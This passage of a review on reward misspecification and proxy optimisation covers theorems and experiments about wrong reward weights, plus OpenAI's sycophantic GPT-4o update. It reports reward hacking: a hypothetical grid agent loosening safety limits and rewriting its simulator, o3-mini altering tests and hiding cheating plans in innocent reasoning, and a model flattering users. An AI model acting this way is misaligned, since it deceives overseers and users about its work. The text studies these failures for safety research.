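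The harm depends partly on how often the proxy is badly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, where pushing the proxy too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong law, where it harms the goal. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the result: as extreme discrepancies become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal at high scores first falls to zero and then turns negative. If only the weights are wrong, the discrepancy is a weighted sum of the same values, which limits how far the proxy can diverge from the goal.

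### Leaving a value out

A *subset proxy* leaves out some of the values that matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and raising any attribute uses limited resources. The robot increases its score on the proxy step by step for as long as it can.

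They prove that if the robot settles on a final outcome, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and free some resources without reducing the proxy score. It could then use those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy score, so the outcome would not be final.

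"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best outcome has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system optimizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no amount can fall below zero, it ends with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, total value rose at first, then levelled off and fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

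An omitted attribute at its minimum is not necessarily a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable or the attribute might matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness, which requires that, for any level of true value, a large enough change to the world in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than that level. They prove that if and only if this condition holds, optimizing any subset proxy pushes true value below any given level, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

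Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. Suppose people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither can be negative, and the limit on resources is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best outcome has 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximizes only happiness ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, people are worse off, because the total fell from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 units of each, they are better off, because the total rose from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak a condition to guarantee a loss. The theorem guarantees one only if beauty could fall low enough, and here it stops at zero.

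The compactness condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Yet a system that ignores beauty makes the same mistake whether or not such a limit exists.

Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every outcome that is best for people, at least one omitted value is above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy then cannot lead to a best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted value is above its minimum today and any feasible world with that value at its minimum would be worse than today's. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than if the system had done nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 units of each value, where optimization makes people worse off, and fails if it starts with 2, where optimization makes them better off.

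These conditions do better because they depend directly on whether the omitted values matter enough. But both concern the long run, and neither indicates how soon the harm occurs. Neth acknowledges this and adds that a short-run result would need stronger assumptions about how the system optimizes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people could avoid the harm by changing the proxy as they go. At each step, they would find the attributes that currently add the most and the least value per unit of cost, and let the robot trade one against the other while everything else stays fixed. Under some further assumptions about the shapes of the value and cost functions, this leads to the best outcome. Neth objects that this method requires people to measure everything, but they use proxies because they cannot do that.

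### When a small weight amounts to leaving a value out

The argument about omitted attributes works because lowering an omitted attribute doesn't reduce the proxy's value. If the attribute has even a small weight, lowering it does reduce that value, so the system lowers it only if the resulting gains in other attributes add more than is lost. Suppose giving up one unit of beauty frees enough resources for r units of happiness. The system continues to give up beauty as long as r is greater than the weight on beauty divided by the weight on happiness. If r is still greater than that ratio when beauty reaches its minimum, a small weight has the same effect as a weight of zero.

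In Neth's example, r shrinks as beauty becomes scarce. When almost no beauty is left, giving up a unit of it adds only about a nineteenth of a unit of happiness. The system therefore drops beauty entirely if beauty's weight is 0.05 or less and happiness's weight is 0.95 or more. If beauty's weight is higher, the system divides the 20 units of resources between beauty and happiness in proportion to their weights.

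| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | Total by equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.49 | 3.35 | 3.29 | 6.64 |
| 0.30 | 3.81 | 2.58 | 6.39 |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.10 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Moving the weight on beauty from 0.50 to 0.49 loses about 0.01%. If the world starts with 3 units of each value, the system leaves people worse off than before only if the weight on beauty is below 0.20. As with the earlier logarithmic values, more resources help the neglected value. With 200 units instead of 20, the system drops beauty only at weights of 0.005 or less.

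Under constant returns, an optimizer can allocate nothing to a value even when its weight is not small. In the 100-hour example, r is 1 however little checking remains, so a weight of 0.49 on checks results in no checking, just as a weight of zero would. Whether a system acts as if a value had been left out therefore depends on the rate of exchange as well as the weight.

### Every value included, at the wrong rates

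Neth mentions that someone who knows two features matter, but not how much each one matters, might use their sum as a proxy. Cross and colleagues call such an objective a *tradeoff proxy*. It can be any continuous function, not just a weighted sum, that increases whenever one value increases and the others stay the same. True human value also increases in this way, but the proxy may trade the values off at different rates.

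Theorem 6.1 describes how bad things can get if training guarantees only that the system has a tradeoff proxy. It applies when the feasible set is bounded. For any level of human value below the best possible, some tradeoff proxy pushes human value down to that level or lower as optimization becomes unlimited if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier is that bad for people.

One direction of the proof relies on the fact that any outcome that maximizes an increasing objective lies on the frontier. Otherwise, the system could score higher by raising one value without lowering another. So if every point on the frontier is better than the chosen level, optimizing a tradeoff proxy cannot lead to an outcome below that level.

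For the other direction, Cross and colleagues start with a bad point on the frontier and construct an increasing objective that scores it above every other feasible outcome. No other feasible outcome has at least as much of every value, so the region above and to the right of the point contains no feasible outcomes. They draw a curve of equal score that runs close to the two edges of this region and touches the feasible set only at the bad point. They then build the objective around this curve so that all other feasible outcomes score lower.

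The paper's example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals, so the frontier is a curve. Every point on the curve is optimal for some tradeoff proxy, including the endpoint where satisfaction is completely sacrificed for more meals. The theorem does not guarantee that an agent that values both will compromise between them, as the owner might expect.

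The theorem is an existence result over all increasing objectives and does not concern small shifts in weights. Suppose that the restaurant's frontier is a quarter circle, in suitable units, and that the agent maximizes a weighted sum of meals and satisfaction. The ratio of satisfaction to meals then equals the ratio of their weights, so satisfaction would fall to a hundredth of the number of meals only if its weight were a hundredth of the weight on meals. Shifting from equal weights to 0.49 and 0.51 would barely change either amount.

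Even a large difference in weights may leave much of the value intact. Cross and colleagues give an example in which people value 2a + b and a system maximizes a + 2b. If a and b can add up to at most 1, people get half of the best possible value. If the possible pairs of a and b instead form a quarter circle, they get 80 percent.

A complete catastrophe, in which the system drives human value to its lowest feasible level, is rarer. Cross and colleagues prove that it requires an outcome that is neither better nor worse than any other feasible outcome on all values at once. They describe feasible sets with such an outcome as possible but not very natural. The 100-hour triangle has no such outcome, because leaving the computer idle is worse than everything else and no tradeoff proxy would choose it. But if the system has to use all 100 hours, every division of the time meets the condition.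 If people weight checks at 0.9, raising the system's weight on results from 0.49 to 0.51 then takes them from the best feasible outcome to the worst. So a small shift can cause a complete catastrophe if the system's weights were already far from the people's and close to a tie.

Cross and colleagues show that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't claim that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce. The obvious candidate favours simple objectives, but the estimate could then be almost anything, depending on the language used to measure simplicity. They also say that the result depends heavily on the shape of the feasible set, and that a tradeoff proxy at least guarantees an outcome on the frontier.

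Their other results allow errors that no reweighting could produce. In one, the agent agrees closely with people about all but a tiny fraction of possible worlds. A catastrophic proxy still always exists, because the agent may give a very high value to the world people consider worst without giving high values to similar worlds. A reweighted sum cannot do this, because it depends on the same amounts as the true objective and so changes the scores of similar outcomes in similar ways.

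For weighted sums, a short calculation gives a guarantee. Let w be the people's weights and v the system's, all positive, and assume that no amount can be negative. Divide each of the people's weights by the system's weight on the same value, and call the smallest of these ratios m and the largest M. The people's score for any outcome is then between m and M times the system's score. If z' is the best outcome for the system and z* the best for people,

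w·z' ≥ m(v·z') ≥ m(v·z*) ≥ (m/M)(w·z*).

People therefore get at least a share m/M of the best they could have had, whatever the shape of the feasible set and however strongly the system optimizes. If they weight results and checks at 0.49 and 0.51 and the system reverses these weights, the share is at least 92 percent. If the system gives a value no weight, M is unbounded and the guarantee fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this case. The guarantee also fails if amounts can be negative, as when a system can do damage as well as good.

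The guarantee depends on the distance between the system's weights and the people's, so a small shift in the system's weights barely changes it. For people who weight checks at 0.9, the guarantee is 11.6 percent when the system's weight on results is 0.49 and 10.7 percent when it is 0.51. But in the 100-hour example, the same shift reduces what they actually get from 100 percent, far above the guarantee, to 11 percent, just above it.

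### How a policy climbs, turns and snaps to another corner

Karwowski and colleagues (2023) described how a system's behavior changes as it optimizes, which none of these theorems does. They studied small artificial environments, far simpler than those of current AI systems, and wanted to explain why the true reward so often rises at first and then falls.

As before, each policy corresponds to a point in a flat-sided set, and each reward function to a direction in which the score rises. Suppose training starts inside the set and always moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The policy moves straight along the proxy's direction until it reaches the boundary. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises during this stretch. At the boundary, the policy has to turn and follow whichever direction along it still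 raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward. The policy may turn many times before it reaches the proxy's best corner, and the true reward may start to fall at any of these turns.

Suppose a system divides 100 hours between results and checks. People weight results at 0.4 and checks at 0.6, but the system weights them at 0.51 and 0.49. It starts with 20 hours on each and 60 hours idle. At first it puts idle hours into both activities almost equally, and the people's score rises from 20 to 49.9. When no idle hours remain, it has 50.6 hours on results and 49.4 on checks. It then moves hours from checks to results, one at a time, until all 100 are on results and the people's score has fallen to 40.

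With weights of 0.49 and 0.51, the first part of the route is nearly the same. The system reaches the edge with 49.4 hours of results and 50.6 of checks, and the people's score is 50.1. It then turns the other way, and their score climbs to 60. Anyone who watched only the first 60 hours of improvement would have trouble telling the two systems apart.

Karwowski and colleagues found the same sudden jump in an environment with two situations and two actions. As the proxy moved away from the true reward, the final policy stayed at one corner until the angle between them passed a threshold, then jumped to another. They also showed that a boundary can make the true reward fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the boundary. In the triangle, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, these angles are about 12 degrees and 1 degree.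 Along the route of fastest improvement, the second angle shrinks with each turn, so a fall becomes more likely the longer the system optimizes.

To find out how common such falls are, they ran experiments on grids, cliff walks, randomly generated environments and branching trees. In each run they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending in more and more of the other. They optimized each proxy with increasing strength, either by shrinking a bonus for random behaviour or by sharpening an exponential rule, and recorded the true reward. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 data points. Drops were less common when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small, and less severe when the agents were short-sighted.

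These experiments vary weights, since each blend is a weighted sum of two rewards. But the second component had no weight in the true reward, and the blends ranged from close to the true reward to very far from it. The 19.3 percent figure covers this whole range and counts drops of any size, so it doesn't show how often a slight change in the weights of values that all matter would cause a drop. The finding about angles suggests that the rate would be lower.

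### Stopping early, or planning for the worst case

The geometry also suggests a way to stop optimizing before the true reward can fall. Suppose the developers don't know the true reward but are confident it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. At each step, they divide the gain in proxy reward by the distance the policy moved. This rate never rises along the route of fastest improvement, and they stop when it drops below sin θ times the rate at which the proxy rises in its own direction. Up to that point, no reward within θ of the proxy has fallen.

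In the triangle, the rate of gain along the edge is only 2 percent of the initial rate, so the rule stops the system at the edge unless the laboratory is sure that the angle is less than about 1.1 degrees. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, stopping there prevents the people from falling from 49.9 to 40. With weights of 0.49 and 0.51, it leaves them at 50.1 when they could have climbed to 60. The laboratory cannot tell which case it is in without knowing its own weights more precisely.

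In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it often gave up a lot of reward. The average loss ranged from about 10 percent in the randomly generated environments to about 44 percent in the cliff walks. The rule improved the true reward in some runs and lost all of it in others. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

The guarantee also depends on the developers' estimate of the angle. If the true reward lies further from the proxy than they believe, the result can be as bad as with no rule. If they overestimate the angle, they are safe but stop too soon. The calculations require a lot of computation in large environments, where developers would have to estimate how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Neth suggests a less demanding version for public policy and AI, which is to stop when things are getting worse. This doesn't require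 knowing the angle, but people may notice a decline late or misjudge its cause.

Karwowski and colleagues also describe an objective that covers all policies, not just those along one route. It picks the policy with the highest worst-case score across all rewards that are the same size as the proxy and within an angle θ of it. They prove that this amounts to maximizing the proxy minus a penalty, which grows with θ and with how far the policy's list of action frequencies points away from the proxy. If no small change to a policy would improve it on this objective, it is also the best policy overall, so step-by-step methods can find it.

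This objective removes the flip in the triangle example. If the laboratory trusts the weights of 0.51 and 0.49 only to within 12 degrees, the division with the best worst case is 51 hours of results and 49 of checks. Any other division would do worse under some set of weights that the laboratory still considers possible. Changing the weights to 0.49 and 0.51 moves two hours from results to checks, whereas the plain weighted sum moves all 100. The drawback is that people with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 never get more than about 50 out of a possible 60, even when the system also gives checks the larger weight.

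### Catastrophe from competence

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. They argue that if an agent is capable enough, almost any such objective leads to catastrophe unless the designer puts an enormous amount of information into it.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The first is a robot that acts without any knowledge of the world or of what its designer wants. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward. It would rearrange the world into something its designer almost certainly doesn't want. The danger comes from competence, since an incompetent agent with the same objective would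 do little damage.

One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a large blackout. The designer could fix this flaw after noticing it, but there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

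The main theorem gives a minimum for how many bits of information about the designer's wishes a safe objective must contain. The minimum is the product of two factors. One grows as good outcomes become rarer among all outcomes. The other is 1/p, where p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If p is small, the objective has to rank many outcomes correctly, because the agent may be unable to reach the ones ranked highest.

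This minimum can be small. If the threshold is 0.5, the baseline for an arbitrary reward (with an allowance for its spread) is 0.01, and p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect objectives to need far more in practice. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of everything it will observe, so they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

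They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even if an objective contains very little information, some version of it, optimized with some limited strength, improves on the harmless baseline. Like the KL penalty on language models, the limit keeps the agent close to a safe starting policy. They leave open whether the theory applies to systems that developers train and then deploy without further learning, since such systems may not be optimizing a fixed objective.

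The main theorem does not cover a small reweighting because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes that share the same reward, but the groups must still be independent of one another. Under a weighted sum, the rewards of different outcomes are closely connected. Someone who knows how many results and checks each plan produces can rank every plan by learning one number, how many checks people would give up for one more result, rather than the terabytes of information.

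That number is enough only if the system already knows what counts as a result and what counts as a check. Most of the information that Marklund and colleagues have in mind would go into these definitions. If a system counts a check as done when a test passes, and it can rewrite the test, its definition is wrong and no choice of weights will fix it. A system that has the right definitions but trades off the values at a slightly wrong rate already has most of the information their theorem requires, and the guarantee for weighted sums limits the kind of error that remains.

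## What experiments show when reward weights are changed

The results so far concern ideal optimizers, which either pick the highest-scoring option or move toward it by a known method. Trained systems do neither exactly, so only experiments can show how much wrong weights matter in practice. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using agents far simpler than today's language models. They gave the agents faulty rewards, some wrong only in their weights, and then made the agents more capable to see whether the faults did more harm.

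### Faulty rewards and more capable agents

Pan and colleagues used four simulations: highway traffic with a few self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they wrote a true reward and at least one faulty version, nine faulty versions in all. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored the resulting behaviour by the true ones. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations, each in a single simulation. A larger network may choose more reliably among known options or find new ones, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

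Pan and colleagues sort the faults into three types. In a *misweighting*, the reward includes the right values but gets their relative importance wrong, so it is a kind of tradeoff proxy. In an *ontological* fault, the reward uses different quantities to stand for the same goal. In a fault of *scope*, the reward measures the right thing in too small an area.

| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Type | Did larger networks lower the true reward? | Suddenly? |
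|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalty on harm to health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
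| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

Larger networks lowered the true reward in one of the four misweightings and in four of the five other cases. Nine cases, all chosen by the researchers, are too few to estimate a rate, but the direction fits the theory, in which wrong rates of exchange between values usually do less damage than a missing or badly measured value. In the one harmful misweighting, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, while the faulty reward rose quickly. Pan and colleagues do not give the weights they used, so we can't tell whether any of the four misweightings was slight.

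One sudden drop occurred in the traffic simulation that rewarded average speed. A small network learned to merge its car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. A large one learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. The many cars already on the highway then kept their speed, so the average rose, while the passengers on the ramp were stuck. The behavior changed without any change in the reward weights because the larger networks had settled on a different option, much as the research system dropped its checks when it discovered a faster way to produce results.

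Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In Riverraid, one faulty reward gave the agent points for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earned points under the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, the true reward fell gradually as networks grew. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost the patient more.

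The table covers only network size, and other kinds of capability change the count. It lists the Riverraid misweighting as harmless, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. (Karwowski and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in about a fifth of their data.) One of the researchers on Pan's team also compared the trained traffic policies with one another by true reward and labeled most of those trained under either misweighting "problematic", 7 of 10 in one case and 9 of 12 in the other. Those labels are relative, so they do not prove that network size caused the problem, but they do cast doubt on the "one in four" figure.

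Across 30 simulated runs of each network, the faulty and true rewards correlated positively in every simulation except the traffic one that rewarded speed. The correlation was weaker after training than near the start. This fits the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

Since people often cannot observe the true reward once a system is in use, Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task. A detector is given a trusted policy and must determine whether another policy is misbehaving. Their simplest detectors ran the new policy and compared its action probabilities at each step with those of the trusted policy. One rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 81 percent of the time for one traffic misweighting and 89 percent for the other, where guessing would give 50. For the missing political cost, the figure was only 45 percent. These figures come from sets of 10 to 23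 policies, and every detector did poorly on at least one task. These detectors can also only detect behaviour that has already changed, so they could not show that a system was close to a border.

### Why ties make a policy fragile

Xu studied the reverse case, in which the system's capability stays the same and the reward changes slightly. The long-run value of each action then changes only a little, but when two actions are tied, the change can make either one better. The details of the proofs show how much of this result applies to a change in weights.

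Xu's theorem on continuity covers the case without ties. A language model chooses each *token*, a word or part of a word, from a finite vocabulary, so a token that is the only best choice stays best until the reward has moved far enough. Xu's bound on the long-run values shows how far. If the reward changes by at most δ anywhere, and γ is again the discount for each step of delay, the best token keeps its place if its long-run value leads the next best by more than

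2δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, a lead of more than 0.2 is enough to keep the choice the same. With a smaller lead, the choice may change, so near-ties are a concern as well as exact ties.

Xu proves that ties cause jumps by working backwards from long-run values to rewards, which is simpler than changing the reward and tracing the effects through every later step. Suppose two tokens, a₁ and a₂, tie for best in some situation. Xu adds a small amount ε to the long-run value of a₂, leaves the value of a₁ unchanged, and computes the reward that would produce these values. The reward for an action equals its long-run value minus the discounted value of the best continuation. The new reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, so it approaches the original as ε shrinks toward zero. But a₂ is the only best choice for every positive ε, so a system that chose a₁ at the tie jumps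 to a₂ however small the change in reward.

Choosing at random among tied tokens does not help. If ten tokens tie, a change of any size that favours one raises its chance of being picked from 10 percent to 100 percent.

Xu extends the argument to models that learn from several rewards, such as one for safety and one for general helpfulness. The model maximizes a weighted sum of these rewards, with weights that can depend on the situation. Xu keeps the weights fixed and changes only the rewards. To produce a jump, Xu adds the same small amount to every reward, which no change in the weights could do. So the theorem on jumps does not show that a small change in the weights causes one. The theorem on continuity still applies to changes in the weights, because if every reward lies between 0 and 1, moving 0.02 of weight from one reward to another changes the total by at most 0.02. The safe distance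 therefore applies as before.

An entropy bonus removes the jumps because it leaves exactly one best policy, so a slight change in reward can no longer switch the model between tied policies. The probabilities then change most when the tokens fall into two groups of equal total probability, one gaining value and the other losing it. Xu notes that the model, now more random, may give noticeable probability to slightly flawed answers that score almost as well as the best ones.

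### Evidence for policy cliffs in language models

The proofs concern the exact best policy for a given reward. To connect them with practice, Xu reinterprets several experiments by other researchers, but these are much weaker evidence.

In one experiment, OpenAI researchers trained versions of o3-mini on coding tasks. When the grader checked only whether the tests passed, the rate at which the model tried to cheat by altering the tests reached nearly 80 percent. When the researchers added a penalty for written reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, the model solved more tasks honestly, but it also learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking reasoning. Xu interprets this as a jump from one strategy to another. However, the penalty was a new term in the reward, and Xu concedes that its size is unknown.

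In a second case, Tingchen Fu and others found that training for correct answers made models worse at following instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct answers rose from 13.6 to 28.4 percent, while the share of answers that met every constraint in the request fell moderately, from 16.0 to 10.5 percent. This illustrates a subset proxy, because the training reward did not count the constraints.

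Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck deliberately changed a reward by giving a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting 0.0003 for each token by which the answer missed a requested length. The model learned to control its length and still reasoned well. Xu presents the penalty as a tie-breaker between equally correct answers. But the weight is small mainly because a token is a small unit, and an answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 points, almost a third of the reward for being correct.

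Changing the mix of training data comes closer to changing priorities. If a third of the prompts are about mathematics, rewards for mathematics make up about a third of the total that training tries to raise, so the proportions act as weights. Xu cites experiments by Yiqing Liang and others, who left out one data set at a time and found large, uneven changes across the remaining tests. But leaving out a data set cuts its weight to zero, and Xu calls this evidence suggestive because it is unclear how much the reward changed.

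An ideal optimizer that could tell from the prompt which subject it was dealing with would do its best on each subject separately, so the proportions would not matter as long as none was zero. Real models respond to the proportions because they have limited capacity and limited training. If this explanation is right, a more capable model might be *less* sensitive to this kind of reweighting.

Xu's own experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters, after some further training. Xu trained it on prompts about safety, human values and general topics, with a separate reward model for each group. Two versions, Model-1 and Model-2, had the same data in the same proportions and differed only in a slight change to the safety reward. They performed quite differently on a range of safety and human-value tests that were unlike the training data. A third version had the same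 rewards as Model-1, but its training data left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Its results also differed widely from Model-1's.

This is the most direct evidence for the theory, but Xu never says how slight the modification was. Each condition also has only one trained model, so the comparison does not show how much two models trained under the same condition would differ. Xu acknowledges that random noise in training makes runs differ. Two separate training programs did give similar final performance, which is some reason to think chance alone would not produce such large differences.

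Neither comparison changed a weight directly. The first changed what one of the rewards measured. The second came closer to changing a weight, because it removed ambiguous prompts, where avoiding harm may conflict with being helpful, and this changed what the model could learn about trading one for the other. Xu says the theory still lacks systematic empirical validation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

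On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI scores each response during reinforcement learning by several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had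 been holding sycophancy in check".

Adding a signal can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 0.60 and all the others together have 0.40. If the developers add a signal with a weight of 0.25, the total becomes 1.25 and the primary signal's share falls to 0.48. OpenAI's update, which added a thumbs-up signal, in part gave more weight to an existing value, because OpenAI already took into account whether users liked the answers. But the update may also have introduced something new, because a thumbs-up records approval in the moment, which differs from whether an answer serves the user.

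Each change had looked beneficial when the company examined it alone. A threshold at which the model switches from candid to flattering answers could explain this. Suppose the two kinds of answer score equally when the weight on approval is 0.50, the weight starts at 0.45, and each of three changes adds 0.02. Any one change raises the weight to 0.47, so the model stays candid, but all three raise it to 0.51, and the model starts to flatter.

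The same history also fits a smooth response. Each change might have made the model a little more flattering without anyone noticing, because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

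OpenAI does not report the weights, or any results for models trained with only some of the changes. The public therefore cannot tell how large the shift in weights was, which change mattered most, or whether the model's behaviour jumped at some point. The developers expected a "fairly subtle" update and got a change in character so obvious that they withdrew the update within days. This shows that they predicted the effect poorly, but the shift behind it may have been large.

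### Weight sweeps in language models

Several research groups have deliberately changed reward weights and recorded the results. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, using the rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity described earlier. They tested three fixed sets of weights, with accuracy at 0.50, 0.33 or 0.25 and the rest split equally between conciseness and clarity. They repeated this with three training algorithms. The table gives accuracy and average answer length, averaged over the checkpoints from each run that no other checkpoint beat on every measure.

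| Algorithm | Accuracy weight 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.2%, 701 tokens | 83.2%, 687 tokens | 83.7%, 650 tokens |
| REINFORCE | 78.9%, 837 tokens | 79.8%, 872 tokens | 77.8%, 676 tokens |
| RLOO | 82.7%, 677 tokens | 82.0%, 720 tokens | 83.0%, 565 tokens |

Halving the weight on accuracy changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. The choice of algorithm mattered more, since GRPO beat REINFORCE by at least three points at every set of weights. Answers became 7 to 19 percent shorter, but not steadily. With two of the algorithms, answers were longer after the first increase in the weight on conciseness.

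One explanation is that the three values hardly conflict on these problems. A short, clear answer can also be correct, so roughly the same behaviour is best across a wide range of weights, just as the combined plan was for the research system. A simpler explanation is that training was too short or too imprecise to bring out the differences.

Another set of runs suggests how noisy these numbers are. Lu and colleagues multiplied the entire reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that varied during training. This leaves the relative weights unchanged and makes no difference to an ideal optimizer, yet the average length differed from that of the ordinary runs by 4 to 136 tokens. Even with GRPO, which in its usual form rescales the rewards for each group of answers and so would cancel such a factor, the length changed by up to 82 tokens. Some of these differences are therefore probably due to chance,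 and the 51-token difference between the first and last GRPO entries in the table could be too.

Jiang and colleagues tested more sets of weights on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained to summarize Reddit posts. One reward model scored the quality of the summary and another scored its faithfulness to the facts. They shifted the weight from one to the other in five equal steps and measured how far the pair of scores moved at each step. The largest movement was about six times the smallest, so it made up between a quarter and 60 percent of the total. The response therefore looks uneven but gradual, since a flip between two extremes would have put nearly all of the movement into one step.

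How unevenly equal steps in weight changed the results depended on the task. In a simulated choice between fishing and collecting wood, the largest movement was less than twice the smallest. In Deep Sea Treasure, where an agent trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, the ratio was 17. For an underpowered car that has to climb a hill, it averaged 75 but varied enormously between runs. These ratios are only a rough guide to jumps, because a ratio is also high when one of the movements is tiny.

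The Reddit experiment changed the weights in steps of 0.2, ten times the shift from 0.49 to 0.51, so it would not show a smaller jump within a step. All the models also started from the same partly trained version and received limited further training, which would tend to keep them alike.

The penalty for departing from the reference model probably mattered as well. Jiang and colleagues set it at 0.05, while Xu used 0.001 in the experiment that found large changes. This fits the exponential rule, which predicts a smoother response under a stronger penalty. But the two experiments also used different tasks and reward scales, and their models differed in size by a factor of more than 100, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

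*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of reward weights for language models that learn to write process models, which are formal descriptions of the steps in a workflow. When the researchers gave correct syntax 60 percent of the weight, the syntax score fell to 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another version of the reward. The language model went from mostly following the notation's rules to mostly breaking them, and its outputs became narrow and repetitive.

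An ideal optimizer could not respond this way, because when one value gains weight and the others keep their proportions, the best option never contains less of that value. The drop therefore points to a failure of training, and the researchers suspect that the lopsided weights made the reward less informative. Reweighting failed completely to steer a Llama model toward the intended value, but it partly steered a Qwen model. Changing weights may therefore alter not only what a system would ideally do but also how well it learns, a risk for developers that the theory of corners and borders leaves out. The reweighting was large, however, so these results provide little evidence about small changes.

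Training length mattered in *SAW* (2026), which presents a method for adjusting weights during training. One test rewarded a model with 1.5 billion parameters for using software tools correctly and for formatting its requests correctly. Changing the weights made the model learn the format sooner, but by the end of training all the versions had reached similar levels on both rewards. Both rewards were then close to their maximum, so there was little left to trade off. The method made a bigger difference on Reddit summaries, where the rewards did not level off like this. Comparing the tool-using models halfway through training would have shown an effect of the weights that later mostly disappeared. In Riverraid, by contrast, the harm from the wrong weights appeared only with longer training.

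### A small shift and greater capability together

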